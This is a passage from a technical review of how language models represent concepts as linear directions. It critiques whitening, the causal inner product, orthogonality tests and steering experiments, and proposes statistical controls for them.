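A single pair can also represent several concepts. Nguyen and Leng give the example of "king" and "queen", which differ in gender, first letter and rank in a deck of cards. Averaging over many pairs helps, because "actor" and "actress" share the difference in gender but not the others. But Park and colleagues had only 11 pairs for male⇒female, 5 for adjectives and their negations with "un-" and 4 for pronouns and their possessives, so peculiarities of individual pairs may still affect the average.

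Tokens that are also parts of other words add noise that researchers can't filter out. The French words "bas" and "est" are tokens in Llama-2, but the same tokens begin "basalt" and "estuary". Each token has one unembedding vector for both uses, so the difference between the vectors for a French word and its translation reflects more than the change of language. Park and colleagues say that this adds a lot of noise to their results.

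Nguyen and Leng replace token pairs with pairs of prompts, such as a truthful and an untruthful one, and take the difference between their activations. They assume that these differences, after a linear map and scaling to unit length, scatter around the concept's direction according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the Gaussian for directions. The best estimate of the direction is then the sum of the differences, each divided by its length after the mapping. One of their two maps is Cov(γ)^½, which uses the covariance rather than its inverse because activations transform in the opposite way to unembedding vectors.

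Under this map, the length of an activation difference δ is √(δ·Cov(γ)δ), the standard deviation across the vocabulary of the changes that δ makes to the tokens' scores. Dividing δ by this length gives equal weight to prompt pairs that change the scores a lot and pairs that change them slightly. The unembedding matrix then affects only how much each pair contributes to the sum, so the result is still a weighted version of the difference vector.

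## Whether orthogonality after whitening shows anything about meaning

Whitening the unembedding vectors makes almost any two unrelated sets of words nearly orthogonal, even nonsense sets. Park and colleagues chose the causal inner product so that causally separable concepts would be orthogonal, but a cosine near zero between two such concepts is weak evidence that the inner product works or that the model represents the concepts separately. Cosines well away from zero are better evidence of meaning, as are concept directions that also fit words the researcher didn't use to compute them.

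### A heatmap of 27 concepts

Park and colleagues computed the causal cosine for each of the 351 pairs of their 27 concepts in Llama-2 7B and plotted the absolute values as a heatmap. Most are close to zero. The larger values form blocks along the diagonal because the list puts related concepts next to each other. The first ten concepts are changes to verbs, such as "accept" to "accepts", and the last four are pairs of languages.

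Capitalization also has a noticeable cosine with every language pair except French⇒Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules, while English and German each have their own. Some of the paper's word pairs fit this explanation because they change capitalization as well as language. For example, the German partner of "ami" is "Freund", and the French partner of "April" is "avril".

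Most separable concepts in Llama-2 were already nearly orthogonal under the Euclidean inner product, perhaps because of initialization or as a side effect of training, but whitening changed some cosines a lot. The direction from frequent to infrequent words, such as "bad" to "terrible", had high Euclidean cosines with many separable concepts and much lower cosines after whitening. English⇒French had low Euclidean cosines with the other language pairs, but after whitening its cosines with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish were high. Its cosine with German⇒Spanish, which doesn't involve French, stayed near zero. In Gemma-2B, only the heatmap of whitened cosines followed the concepts' meanings.

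### Concepts in a hierarchy

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extend the framework to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "animal". They define such a concept by the set of tokens that have the attribute. "Mammal" is subordinate to "animal" because every mammal word is also an animal word.

Park and colleagues also place a stricter requirement on steering vectors. Adding the vector for "animal", ℓ_animal, must make animal words more likely without changing the odds between concepts below it, such as mammal and bird. For example, it must not change the odds of "dog" over "cat", so ℓ_animal must have the same inner product with both tokens. This inner product therefore has one value for all animal words and another for all other words. A suitable choice of origin makes the second value zero, and they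 use the first as the vector's length.

With lengths as well as directions, concept vectors can be added and subtracted. Park and colleagues prove that, under the causal inner product,

ℓ_animal·(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal changes the odds of mammals against other animals. This is a contrast within the animals, so ℓ_animal has to be orthogonal to the difference. By the same reasoning, ℓ_animal is orthogonal to mammal⇒bird. A concept with several values becomes a polytope with one corner per value, so mammal, bird and fish form a triangle orthogonal to ℓ_animal.

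To test this, they used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They took the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They centered and whitened the unembedding vectors, then estimated a vector for each category with a variant of linear discriminant analysis.

In the noun hierarchy, the cosine between a parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference was close to zero. Sibling categories such as mammal and bird had similar vectors, as the theory predicts if both contain the animal vector. When Park and colleagues centered the unembedding vectors but didn't whiten them, the parent vectors were no longer orthogonal to the differences. The results in LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same.

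Because the method needs single-token words, it can't represent that Babe Ruth was a baseball player, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out.

### Emotions, nonsense and random vectors

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) argue in the post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these patterns appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. The post expands a shorter one, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. They ran the original code on three new inputs:

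- Six families of emotion words, including joy, sadness and anger.
- Five nonsense categories of roughly 100 unrelated objects each. One contains "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".
- The original animal categories, but with a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

The plots looked much like those for animals in the trained model. Nonsense categories also formed polytopes, as expected, since any three points not on one line form a triangle.

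They also give an example in which orthogonality is exact. Take a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in a space with at least six dimensions. Call a, b and c "bleggs" and the others "rubes", and let "lant" be a category containing only a. If whitening makes the six token vectors orthogonal and equally long, the vector for "blegg" can be (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)/3 and the vector for "lant" (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting the blegg vector from the lant vector gives (2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/3, whose inner product with the blegg vector is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0. So the theorem holds for made-up categories as well as real ones.

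### What whitening does to any vocabulary

A calculation gives the cosines to expect without any meaning in the vectors. Let X be the matrix with one row for each of the V tokens, containing its unembedding vector minus the vocabulary mean. Whitening multiplies X by Cov(γ)^(−½), where Cov(γ) = XᵀX/V. The inner products between the whitened token vectors are then the entries of

V·P, with P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

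P is the orthogonal projection onto the space that the columns of X span, so the whitened inner products depend only on which d-dimensional subspace of the V-dimensional space those columns span.

Even that information disappears if V is at most d + 1 and the centered vectors have full rank, V − 1. (If V is less than d + 1, the covariance has no inverse, so a pseudo-inverse is used.) The columns then span all lists of V numbers that sum to zero, so P is the same for every such vocabulary of size V. The tokens become the corners of a regular simplex, the generalization of an equilateral triangle. Because of the centering, their vectors have cosine −1/(V − 1) instead of the 0 in the blegg example. But differences of disjoint pairs are orthogonal, and differences that start from the same token have cosine 0.5, as the example requires.

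In the three-word vocabulary from the discussion of tokenizers, the cosine of 0.5 between the female and French directions after whitening would have been the same for any three words in two dimensions that weren't on one line.

Whitening can even hide a concept that the original vectors represent well. In the four-token vocabulary, king⇒queen and roi⇒reine were the same vector, (2, 0). If we add a third dimension and move "reine" a tiny distance along it, the two differences remain almost identical. But the four tokens now have full rank, so whitening turns them into a regular tetrahedron, in which king⇒queen and roi⇒reine are opposite edges and therefore orthogonal.

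Real vocabularies have many more tokens than dimensions, so the result is only approximate. Because P is a projection, P² = P, and each diagonal entry equals the sum of the squares in its row. Statisticians call the diagonal entry for a token its leverage, h. The leverages add up to d, so if all tokens have the same leverage, h = d/V. The squared cosines between one token and all the others then add up to

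(h − h²)/h² = (1 − h)/h = V/d − 1.

Dividing by the number of other tokens, which is about V, and taking the square root gives a root-mean-square cosine of

√((1 − h)/(hV)).

| Model | Tokens V | Dimensions d | Leverage h | Sum of squared cosines per token | Root-mean-square cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 32,000 | 4,096 | 0.128 | 6.8 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-2B | 256,000 | 2,048 | 0.008 | 124 | 0.022 |

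Training can change these averages only by giving tokens unequal leverage, but it can change how the sum is distributed. In Llama-2, a token could have a cosine of about 0.015 with every other token, or a cosine of 0.5 with 27 related tokens and 0 with the rest. The objection therefore applies to near-orthogonality on average, which is built in, but not to which tokens are exceptions, because whitening doesn't determine them.

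### The heatmap against chance

Directions computed from unrelated words have about the same root-mean-square cosine as single tokens, 0.015 in Llama-2. Randomly chosen word pairs would therefore also produce many near-zero cells like those in the heatmap. As Golechha and colleagues note, the cosines between separable concepts would have to be clearly smaller than this baseline to be evidence that those concepts are special.

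The blocks need a separate check because some concepts share words. The verb concepts connect four forms of a verb, and Park and colleagues' examples include "add" to "adding", "adding" to "adds" and "adding" to "added". If the token vectors were all orthogonal and two concepts started from the same list of verbs, the cosine between their directions would be 0.5, whatever the words meant.

If two lists have n₁ and n₂ pairs and share m starting words, the cosine is m/(2√(n₁n₂)). For verb⇒third person (32 pairs) and verb⇒past tense (47 pairs), this is at most 0.41. Shared words could therefore produce much of the verb block. They could also explain why English⇒French has high causal cosines with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish but not with German⇒Spanish.

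The capitalization result is harder to explain this way. A list of pairs such as "always" and "Always" is unlikely to share words with a list of French and German nouns, so the cosine probably reflects a common direction from lowercase to capitalized words. The result also shows that the French⇒German pairs differ in more than language.

The same issue arises on a larger scale in Marinov and colleagues' study of eight languages, which form 28 language pairs. There are 378 ways to choose two of those pairs, and in 168 of them the two pairs share a language. Unrelated vectors would give a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 in those 168 cases if each language had a single word list, and about 0 in the other 210. Cosines of 0.5 therefore don't show that a model relates languages to one another.

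Their finding that an Italian⇒Portuguese direction also separates French from Spanish contexts is more informative, because the two pairs have no language in common. But a few tokens shared between languages could still contribute to the result. For example, "música" is both Spanish and Portuguese, and has the same unembedding vector in both.

### Controls for the hierarchy

In a reply to the objection on the forum LessWrong, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described those added in the paper's second version. One baseline replaces each category's parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine is then far from zero, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that high dimensionality alone doesn't explain the orthogonality.

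The random-parent baseline is much weaker than it looks because, as Lee and colleagues point out, it mostly shows that a random vector has non-zero length. If the child z and the random parent r are orthogonal, then (z − r)·r = −‖r‖². If they also have equal length, the cosine between z − r and r is −0.71. Any set of unrelated vectors would pass the test.

The second baseline shuffles the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that "mammal" becomes a random set of words inside a larger random set called "animal". The parent vector is still orthogonal to the child-minus-parent difference. Park and colleagues explain this by set inclusion. Suppose the whitened token vectors are orthogonal with squared length L, and each category's vector is the mean of its tokens' vectors. If the parent has N tokens, the inner product of the parent and child means is L/N, which is also the squared length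 of the parent mean. The difference between the two means is therefore orthogonal to the parent mean, whatever words the sets contain.

A reader of the post by Golechha and colleagues made a similar point about its plots. The "animal" direction uses the mammal words, and the direction for all nonsense words uses the words in each nonsense category, so the reader asked why anyone would expect the plots to look different.

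To remove the effect of set inclusion, Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from an independently chosen 70% of its words. The cosine then became clearly negative with shuffled vectors (they mention −0.2) but stayed close to zero with the real ones.

The same calculation accounts for the −0.2. Only 70% of the child's chosen words are now among the parent's chosen words, so the inner product of the two means falls to 0.7 of the parent's squared length. If the child has a share ρ of the parent's words, the cosine is

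−0.3/√(1/ρ − 0.4),

which is −0.24 for a child with half the parent's words, −0.21 for 40% and −0.10 for 10%.

The real vectors avoid this drop because mammal words left out of the "animal" estimate score as highly on the animal vector as those included. Orthogonality between the parent and the difference means that the average mammal word scores the same on the animal vector as the average animal word. The important finding is therefore that the category vectors generalize to new words, and the orthogonality follows from that.

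Park and colleagues also tested generalization directly. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and scored the other 30% on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out words scored near 1 with the real vectors and near 0 with the shuffled ones.

If a category's vector is the mean of n words with average pairwise cosine c, a held-out word scores nc/(1 + (n − 1)c) on average. With 35 words, which is 70% of the words in each of the smallest categories, a score of 0.9 requires an average cosine of about 0.2. That is nine times the root-mean-square cosine for Gemma-2B, and the cosines of unrelated words would be positive about as often as negative.

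| Test | Real vectors | Expected from unrelated vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Parent against child minus parent, all words | near 0 | 0 |
| Same, with a random category as parent | far from 0 | −0.71 at equal lengths |
| Same, with independent 70% samples | near 0 | −0.1 to −0.24 |
| Score of held-out words | near 1 | 0 |
| Cosine between sibling categories | substantial | near 0 |

Only the last three tests distinguish the model's vectors from random ones, and even these may overstate how much the vectors represent specific categories. Gemma's vocabulary includes pieces of words, other languages and code, so shuffling the whole vocabulary removes everything English nouns have in common. The similarity between mammal and bird could therefore come partly from both being sets of English nouns. Shuffling only among the nouns in WordNet would be a stricter test. Vectors for nonsense categories of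 ordinary nouns might also generalize to held-out nouns better than vectors from a shuffled vocabulary do.

Another account of the hierarchy doesn't require orthogonality. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses how often words appear near one another to predict that the leading principal components of word vectors separate broad branches of a hierarchy, and later ones separate finer branches. The paper reports this pattern in both word2vec and language models, and concludes that the hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

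### Steering by parent concepts

Park and colleagues also tested what the hierarchical vectors do to predictions. They added a unit-length vector for a contrast between two parent categories to the final activation. They then measured the change in log odds between words from the two parents, and between words from two categories below one of them. Here are the means and standard deviations over word pairs:

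| Vector added | Words from the parents | Words from two child categories |
|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The parent contrasts changed a lot and the child contrasts hardly changed on average, as the theory predicts. But Park and colleagues estimated these vectors from all the words in each category, including the words they tested, so random sets of words would show the same pattern. A whitened token vector in Gemma-2B has an average squared length of 2,048, so for two random sets of n words each, the expected change between the parents' words is √(2,048 × 2/n). This is 9.0 for 50 words and 2.9 for 500. The expected difference between two subsets of one parent's words would be zero. Without held-out words, a change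 of 5 or 10 is hard to interpret.

In whitened coordinates, the vocabulary has variance 1 along every direction, so adding a random unit vector shifts the log odds between two random tokens by an amount with standard deviation √2, or about 1.4. The standard deviations for the child categories are similar, from 1.14 to 1.54. The parent vector therefore leaves the average odds of reptiles over mammals unchanged, but shifts the odds of a particular reptile over a particular mammal about as much as a random vector would.

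### Joy and sadness

Golechha and colleagues also object that whitening makes opposites look orthogonal. Joy and sadness are opposites, so they expected words for joy to have negative scores on the sadness vector, but the scores were spread around zero. They conclude that whitening breaks the association between directions and concepts and makes it impossible to steer both ways.

Whitening can't make opposite vectors orthogonal. It multiplies every vector by the same matrix W, so v and −v become Wv and −Wv, and their cosine is still −1. If the joy and sadness vectors weren't opposite after whitening, they weren't opposite before it either. Whitening can still change the angle between vectors that aren't parallel.

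The joy and sadness vectors weren't opposite because the code compares each category with the mean of the whole vocabulary. The sadness vector therefore represents being a sadness word, as opposed to any other token, and the joy vector represents being a joy word. Both contain whatever emotion words have in common. Likewise, after whitening, concepts A and B in the two-dimensional example are orthogonal when measured from the corpus mean and opposite when measured from their own mean.

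A researcher can steer from sadness to joy by adding the difference ℓ_joy − ℓ_sadness, and steer back by subtracting it. The hierarchical paper uses such differences to represent contrasts. Anthropic also used the mean over emotions as the origin for its emotion vectors, in which joy and sadness had a negative cosine.

The plots didn't test the relation between joy and sadness. Park pointed out that the plot supposedly showing the sadness vector orthogonal to the sadness-minus-joy difference used only the vectors for sadness and for all emotions. Park estimated a joy vector from the same word lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and the difference.

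The theorem requires the cosine between a parent and its difference from a child to be 0, so joy and sadness don't look like a parent and child. However, the 0.68 isn't strong evidence of structure, since two unrelated vectors of equal length would give 0.71. The 0.22 is more informative because it is ten times the typical chance value for Gemma-2B, and its positive sign fits two categories that are both emotions. Words that appear in more than one emotion's list could also contribute.

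### Better tests of orthogonality

A useful control removes the meaning but keeps the rest of the calculation the same. For categories, a researcher can apply one random permutation of the tokens to all the word lists. This preserves the lists' sizes, overlaps and nesting, so any cosine that remains comes from the method. Repeating this a thousand times gives a distribution to compare with the real cosines. Permuting only among tokens with the same part of speech, capitalization and approximate frequency also tests whether the result depends on something more specific than those properties.

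Concepts defined by word pairs need a different shuffle, because pairing the same words differently leaves the average difference unchanged. The researcher can instead reverse randomly chosen pairs, so that "king" to "queen" becomes "queen" to "king", for example. This keeps the words but removes the consistent direction. The test needs enough pairs to be informative, but Park and colleagues had only four for pronoun⇒possessive. Four pairs allow eight distinct arrangements if the overall sign doesn't matter, so even the most extreme result would have a one in eight chance of occurring at random. A second control draws new random pairs with matching frequency and capitalization to test whether any words of the same kind would give the same cosines.

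A researcher can use held-out tokens to avoid the effect of shared words. To compare verb⇒third person with verb⇒past tense, she can estimate each direction from a different half of the verbs. Unrelated vectors would then give a cosine near 0 instead of 0.5, so a large cosine would reflect something that different verbs have in common. For a steering test, she can measure the change in log odds only on words not used to estimate the vector.

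None of these controls shows that a near-zero cosine is meaningful, because an estimate that is mostly noise is also nearly orthogonal to everything. Thing⇒part, for example, had no consistent direction in Llama-2, so its low cosines with other concepts are not evidence of how the model represents parts. The split-half check suggested earlier for whitened difference vectors can measure this noise when applied to the word pairs. If, for each of two concepts, the estimates from the two halves have a cosine of only 0.3, the measured cosine between the concepts would be about 0.3 even if their true directions were identical. A measured cosine of 0.05 would then correspond to a true one of about 0.17.

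Whether whitening is useful is a separate question from whether orthogonality is meaningful. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders on unembedding vectors after the causal transformation. In a comparison without the transformation, meant to test the importance of the causal inner product, the features were completely different and didn't seem to have any coherent meaning. This judgment is based on examples, and whitening may simply make the autoencoder easier to train. But the comparison does test whether the transformation helps researchers find interpretable features, and it doesn't depend on how many concepts come out orthogonal.

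## Which inner product applies at which layer

The causal inner product u·Cov(γ)⁻¹v compares directions made from token vectors. Steering vectors are changes to activations, so the inner product that compares them in the same geometry is u·Cov(γ)v. Activation whitening uses the inverse covariance of the activations, giving u·Σ⁻¹v, which can rank the same directions in the opposite order from u·Cov(γ)v.

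### The causal inner product on activations

Causal whitening multiplies each unembedding vector by Cov(γ)^(−½), so we must multiply each activation by Cov(γ)^½ to keep the tokens' scores the same. The ordinary inner product of two transformed activations g and h is then

(Cov(γ)^½g)·(Cov(γ)^½h) = g·Cov(γ)h.

In the four-token vocabulary, Cov(γ) has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). The steering vectors are (2, −2) for male⇒female and (0, 4) for English⇒French. Their angle depends on the matrix M in g·Mh:

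| Matrix M | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (Euclidean) | −0.71 | 135° |
| Cov(γ) | 0 | 90° |
| Cov(γ)⁻¹ | −0.95 | 162° |

A researcher who applies the unembedding formula to activations by mistake gets the last row.

A steering vector's length under Cov(γ) reflects its effect on the tokens' scores, while its length under Σ⁻¹ is measured in standard deviations of the activations.

### When it agrees with activation whitening

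The two inner products give the same angles if Σ⁻¹ is a multiple of Cov(γ), or equivalently if Σ·Cov(γ) is a multiple of the identity. This means that activations vary most where token vectors vary least, in exact inverse proportion. The condition doesn't depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates that preserves the scores turns the product into A⁻ᵀ Σ Cov(γ) Aᵀ, which is a multiple of the identity exactly when Σ·Cov(γ) is.

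Exact agreement can't hold for every corpus, because Σ depends on the texts and Cov(γ) doesn't. If novels and computer code give activation covariances of different shapes, at most one of them can match.

Nguyen and Leng computed the singular values of the centered unembedding matrix for the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. These values measure how far the token vectors spread in each direction. They lie in a narrow range, so Cov(γ) is fairly close to a multiple of the identity, and the causal inner product on activations is fairly close to the Euclidean one. In these models, activation whitening would agree with the causal inner product only if the final activations also spread nearly equally in all directions.

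The final activations of Qwen2.5-7B are spread unevenly across directions. By Quemy's count, 90% of their variance lies in less than a quarter of the directions that an even spread would need. Llama 2 is a different model with its own unembedding matrix, so this result only suggests what to expect there.

Quemy's steering experiment in GPT-2 small fits partial agreement, since vectors along the directions of highest variance had about a fifth of the effect of random vectors. But the top two directions have on average about 3,400 times the variance of the others, so activation whitening would shrink them by much more than a factor of five relative to the others.

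Nguyen and Leng also compared steering vectors that used Cov(γ) with ones that used the Euclidean length. The vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, but this is weak evidence about the choice of inner product, because both are weighted sums of the same activation differences.

### Fisher information changes with context

Cov(γ) has another interpretation, which shows its main limitation. Fisher information measures how quickly a probability distribution changes as its parameters change. Here the parameters are the coordinates of the final activation h. The gradient of a token's log probability is

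∇ log P(y | h) = γ(y) − E[γ | h],

the token's vector minus the average token vector under the current prediction. The Fisher information matrix is the average of this gradient times its own transpose, which is Cov_h(γ), the probability-weighted covariance that dual steering uses. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, writes it as Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where the rows of W are the unembedding vectors and p lists the probabilities.

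The causal inner product on activations is the Fisher information at h = 0, where Cov_h(γ) equals Cov(γ). Real models don't make predictions there, because the final normalization keeps activations away from zero.

We can see the effect of context by adding a fifth token, "the", with vector (−1.5, −0.5), to the four-token vocabulary. The table gives the angle between the gender and language directions, (2, 0) and (1, 1), under Cov_h(γ)⁻¹.

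| Activation h | Probability of "the" | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.2% | 92° |
| (0, 0) | 20% | 116° |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 59% | 130° |

The angle would be 90° in every context without "the", because the other four vectors form a parallelogram and the model would always predict gender and language independently. "The" has neither a gender nor a language, and its vector lies off to one side. The more probable "the" is, the more correlated the two directions are.

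In this geometry, there is more than one kind of straight line between two activations. In the paper that introduced dual steering, Park and colleagues tested this with MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with pictures through a softmax. At the midpoint between the activations for "a black dog" and "a white dog", the model favored pictures of a black-and-white dog. When they instead averaged the mean picture vectors of the two predictions, the model gave probability to both pictures of black dogs and pictures of white dogs.

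### Steering with the changing metric

Dual steering multiplies a probe's weights by Cov_h(γ)⁻¹ and updates the covariance as the activation moves. This causes problems in practice when the model makes a confident prediction, because the covariance becomes nearly singular. If a model gives all its probability to "father" and "uncle", the token vectors vary only along the line between those two words, and the covariance has no information about the direction toward "mother".

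Park and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity before solving for each step. At first, this moves the activation towards less certain predictions, where the concept varies more. With a very large multiple, the method would reduce to adding the probe's weights.

Experiments at the last layer of Gemma-3-4B compared dual steering with adding a direction directly, using contexts from web text and four concepts, three changes of verb form and English⇒French. They used two kinds of probe direction: the difference between activations for two groups of contexts, and the difference between the mean predicted token vectors, E[γ | h], for the same groups. Each direction was both added directly and used as the probe for dual steering. Both methods raised the probability of the target form to nearly 1. Dual steering better preserved the total probability of the word pairs, the distribution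 over everything unrelated to the concept, and the ranking of the unrelated options.

Although the ranking still changed, adding the difference vector directly often preserved the first two of these quantities well, as the distinction between probe directions and steering vectors would predict. A difference vector is already a change in activations, so adding it involves no mismatch.

The theorem behind dual steering assumes that the probe's score fully determines the concept's probability. This wasn't quite true in the experiments, where steered activations usually gave the concept a lower probability than natural activations with the same probe score. Dual steering still showed an advantage, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it under these conditions.

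### From a middle layer to the output

The theorems about the causal inner product, their extension to hierarchies, and Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues' account of why linear directions arise all start from the output formula, in which a token's score is h·γ(y). Lee and colleagues point out that this formula applies only to the final activation, so these results cover only the last layer. However, studies of sentiment and detoxification found that probing and steering worked best in the middle layers.

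Between a middle layer and the output, the remaining layers apply nonlinear functions, rescale the activation and move information between token positions. For a small change δ to one activation, the Jacobian J approximates their effect on the final activation at the same position as Jδ. J is a matrix of derivatives and depends on the context. The chain rule then carries the Fisher information back to the middle layer:

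KL divergence ≈ ½ δ·(Jᵀ Cov_h(γ) J)δ.

Suppose the later layers triple the second coordinate, so J = diag(1, 3). The gender vector (2, −2) becomes (2, −6) at the output. It still raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 4, but it lowers those of "roi" over "king" by 4. The right vector at the middle layer is (2, −2/3). Using Cov(γ) directly at a middle layer, as Nguyen and Leng do, amounts to treating J as the identity.

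Carrying the metric back gives a different metric for each context, because J changes with context. The approximation holds only for small changes, while steering vectors are often large. The formula also includes only the effect on the next-token prediction. A change at a middle layer can affect predictions at later positions through attention, and a complete metric would have to include those effects.

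Researchers can avoid J by using the activations instead. The argument for reading a concept with the Σ⁻¹ inner product doesn't involve the softmax, so it applies at any layer where the two classes have roughly the same covariance. But Σ describes only the activations that texts produce, not how later layers respond to them.

### The atomic inner product

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, propose another inner product, the atomic inner product, for use at every layer. They assume that each activation is a combination of a few "atoms", the basic units of the model's representations. Under the atomic inner product, the atoms are orthogonal and have equal length. If the columns of D are the atoms, its matrix is proportional to (DDᵀ)⁻¹, by the same algebra that gave (GGᵀ)⁻¹ for concept directions.

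The atoms are unknown, so Hu and colleagues estimate the matrix as E[kkᵀ]⁻¹, where k is an activation, from 100,000 activations per layer on Wikipedia text. This resembles activation whitening without mean-centering, since

E[kkᵀ] = Σ + μμᵀ,

where Σ is the total covariance and μ is the mean activation. If the atoms' strengths vary independently and by equal amounts, Σ is proportional to DDᵀ, but E[kkᵀ] has the extra term μμᵀ. Under these assumptions, subtracting the mean would give a better estimate.

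The extra term matters in the earlier two-dimensional example. With mean (10, 0) and covariance diag(4, 1), the matrix E[kkᵀ] is diag(104, 1). The raw class means (12, 1) and (12, −1) have a cosine of 0.16 under the inverse of this matrix, compared with 0.986 under the Euclidean inner product. Their shifts from the corpus mean, (2, 1) and (2, −1), have a cosine of −0.93 under the same inverse, although activation whitening makes them orthogonal. The uncentered version shrinks any difference that lies along the offset.

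Hu and colleagues tested the atomic inner product on the activations of 128 named entities in models from the GPT, Pythia, Llama and Gemma families. The typical angle between two activations was far from 90° at every layer under the Euclidean inner product, but about 90° under the atomic inner product. They take this as evidence that the atomic inner product captures the underlying geometry.

The algebra gives this result for almost any set of activations. If two activations come independently from the sample used to estimate the matrix, their average inner product is

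μ·(Σ + μμᵀ)⁻¹μ = a/(1 + a), with a = μ·Σ⁻¹μ,

which is always below 1. The average squared length equals the number of dimensions, 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. The typical cosine must therefore be close to zero, whatever the model has learned. The entities were not part of the Wikipedia sample, so the test does show that the estimate carries over to new activations.

Hu and colleagues also argue that the freedom to change coordinates at the softmax extends to all layers. The residual stream is a sum, so multiplying the final activation by A is the same as multiplying every update in the sum by A. But the layers also read from the stream, and networks such as Llama divide an activation by its length before each reading. The weights can compensate for a rotation or a uniform rescaling of the whole stream, but not for a general matrix A, because it changes the lengths of different activations by different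 factors. The case against Euclidean angles is therefore weaker in the residual stream than at the unembedding.

### Which transformations count as no change

Yao and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in what they treat as the same representation. To state one of these claims, a researcher has to specify the object (such as a steering vector, a probe or a subspace), how she obtained it, what she asserts about it, and which transformations of the activations change only how the representation is described. These transformations form a group, and the rule for how they change each object is a group action.

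If the activations change by h → Ah + t, a difference vector changes by d → Ad and a probe direction by w → A⁻ᵀw. Yao and colleagues consider three nested groups of such transformations. A claim that holds under a larger group is stronger. The smallest group contains rotations, reflections and shifts of the origin, which preserve lengths and angles. The next adds uniform rescaling, which preserves only angles. The largest allows any invertible matrix A, which need not preserve either.

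Researchers can switch between groups without noticing. Yao and colleagues cite research on refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who used one difference vector in two experiments. In the first, they added the vector to activations at its original length, so the result depends on that length. In the second, they scaled it to unit length and removed that direction, so the result depends only on the line the vector spans. Both experiments worked, but they support different claims about a "refusal direction".

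The two-dimensional example uses the shifts (2, 1) and (2, −1) with within-class covariance diag(4, 1). It shows which quantities each change preserves. A rotation leaves every number in the table unchanged.

| Quantity | Original or rotated | Every coordinate doubled | First coordinate tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two shifts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Whitened cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
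| Whitened cosine with 1 added to each variance | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| AUROC of the best probe for A | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| AUROC with A's shift as the probe | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Like the causal inner product, the whitened cosine doesn't change when activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix A, because Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and the factors of A cancel. Adding a constant to the variances breaks this invariance, as would keeping only the directions of highest variance. The accuracy of the best linear probe is also unchanged, since its weights can change to give the same scores, but training can remove this invariance. With a penalty on the squared length of the weights, which is common in logistic regression, only rotations and shifts leave the result unchanged.

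Shifts of the origin matter as well. The uncentered atomic inner product is sensitive to them even though it survives any invertible matrix.

A claim about the model should stay true under any change to its weights that leaves the outputs the same, so the researcher isn't entirely free to choose the group of transformations. The smallest group she can use depends on where in the model she takes the vectors. In attention, for example, the model compares a query vector q from one position with a key vector k from another through the product q·k. Multiplying the keys by any invertible matrix and the queries by its inverse transpose leaves this product unchanged. Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, allows fewer transformations, but they can still change the cosines between keys.

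KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys, and it uses these cosines to choose which ones. Two sets of weights that give the same outputs could therefore lead it to discard different keys. Yao and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between keys as (k₁ − k₂)·Ω(k₁ − k₂), where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries. This is the average squared change in the attention scores when one key replaces the other. Like Cov(γ) at the last layer, it measures vectors by their effect on the products that the model computes from them.

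Yao and colleagues, citing Kornblith and colleagues, note a limit on similarity measures that are unaffected by any invertible linear transformation. When there are at least as many dimensions as texts and the activations are linearly independent, such a measure gives the same result for any two sets of activations. The regular simplex that whitening produces from a small vocabulary is an example. A whitened cosine can therefore be independent of the coordinates and still contain no information about the model, unless there are many more texts than dimensions.
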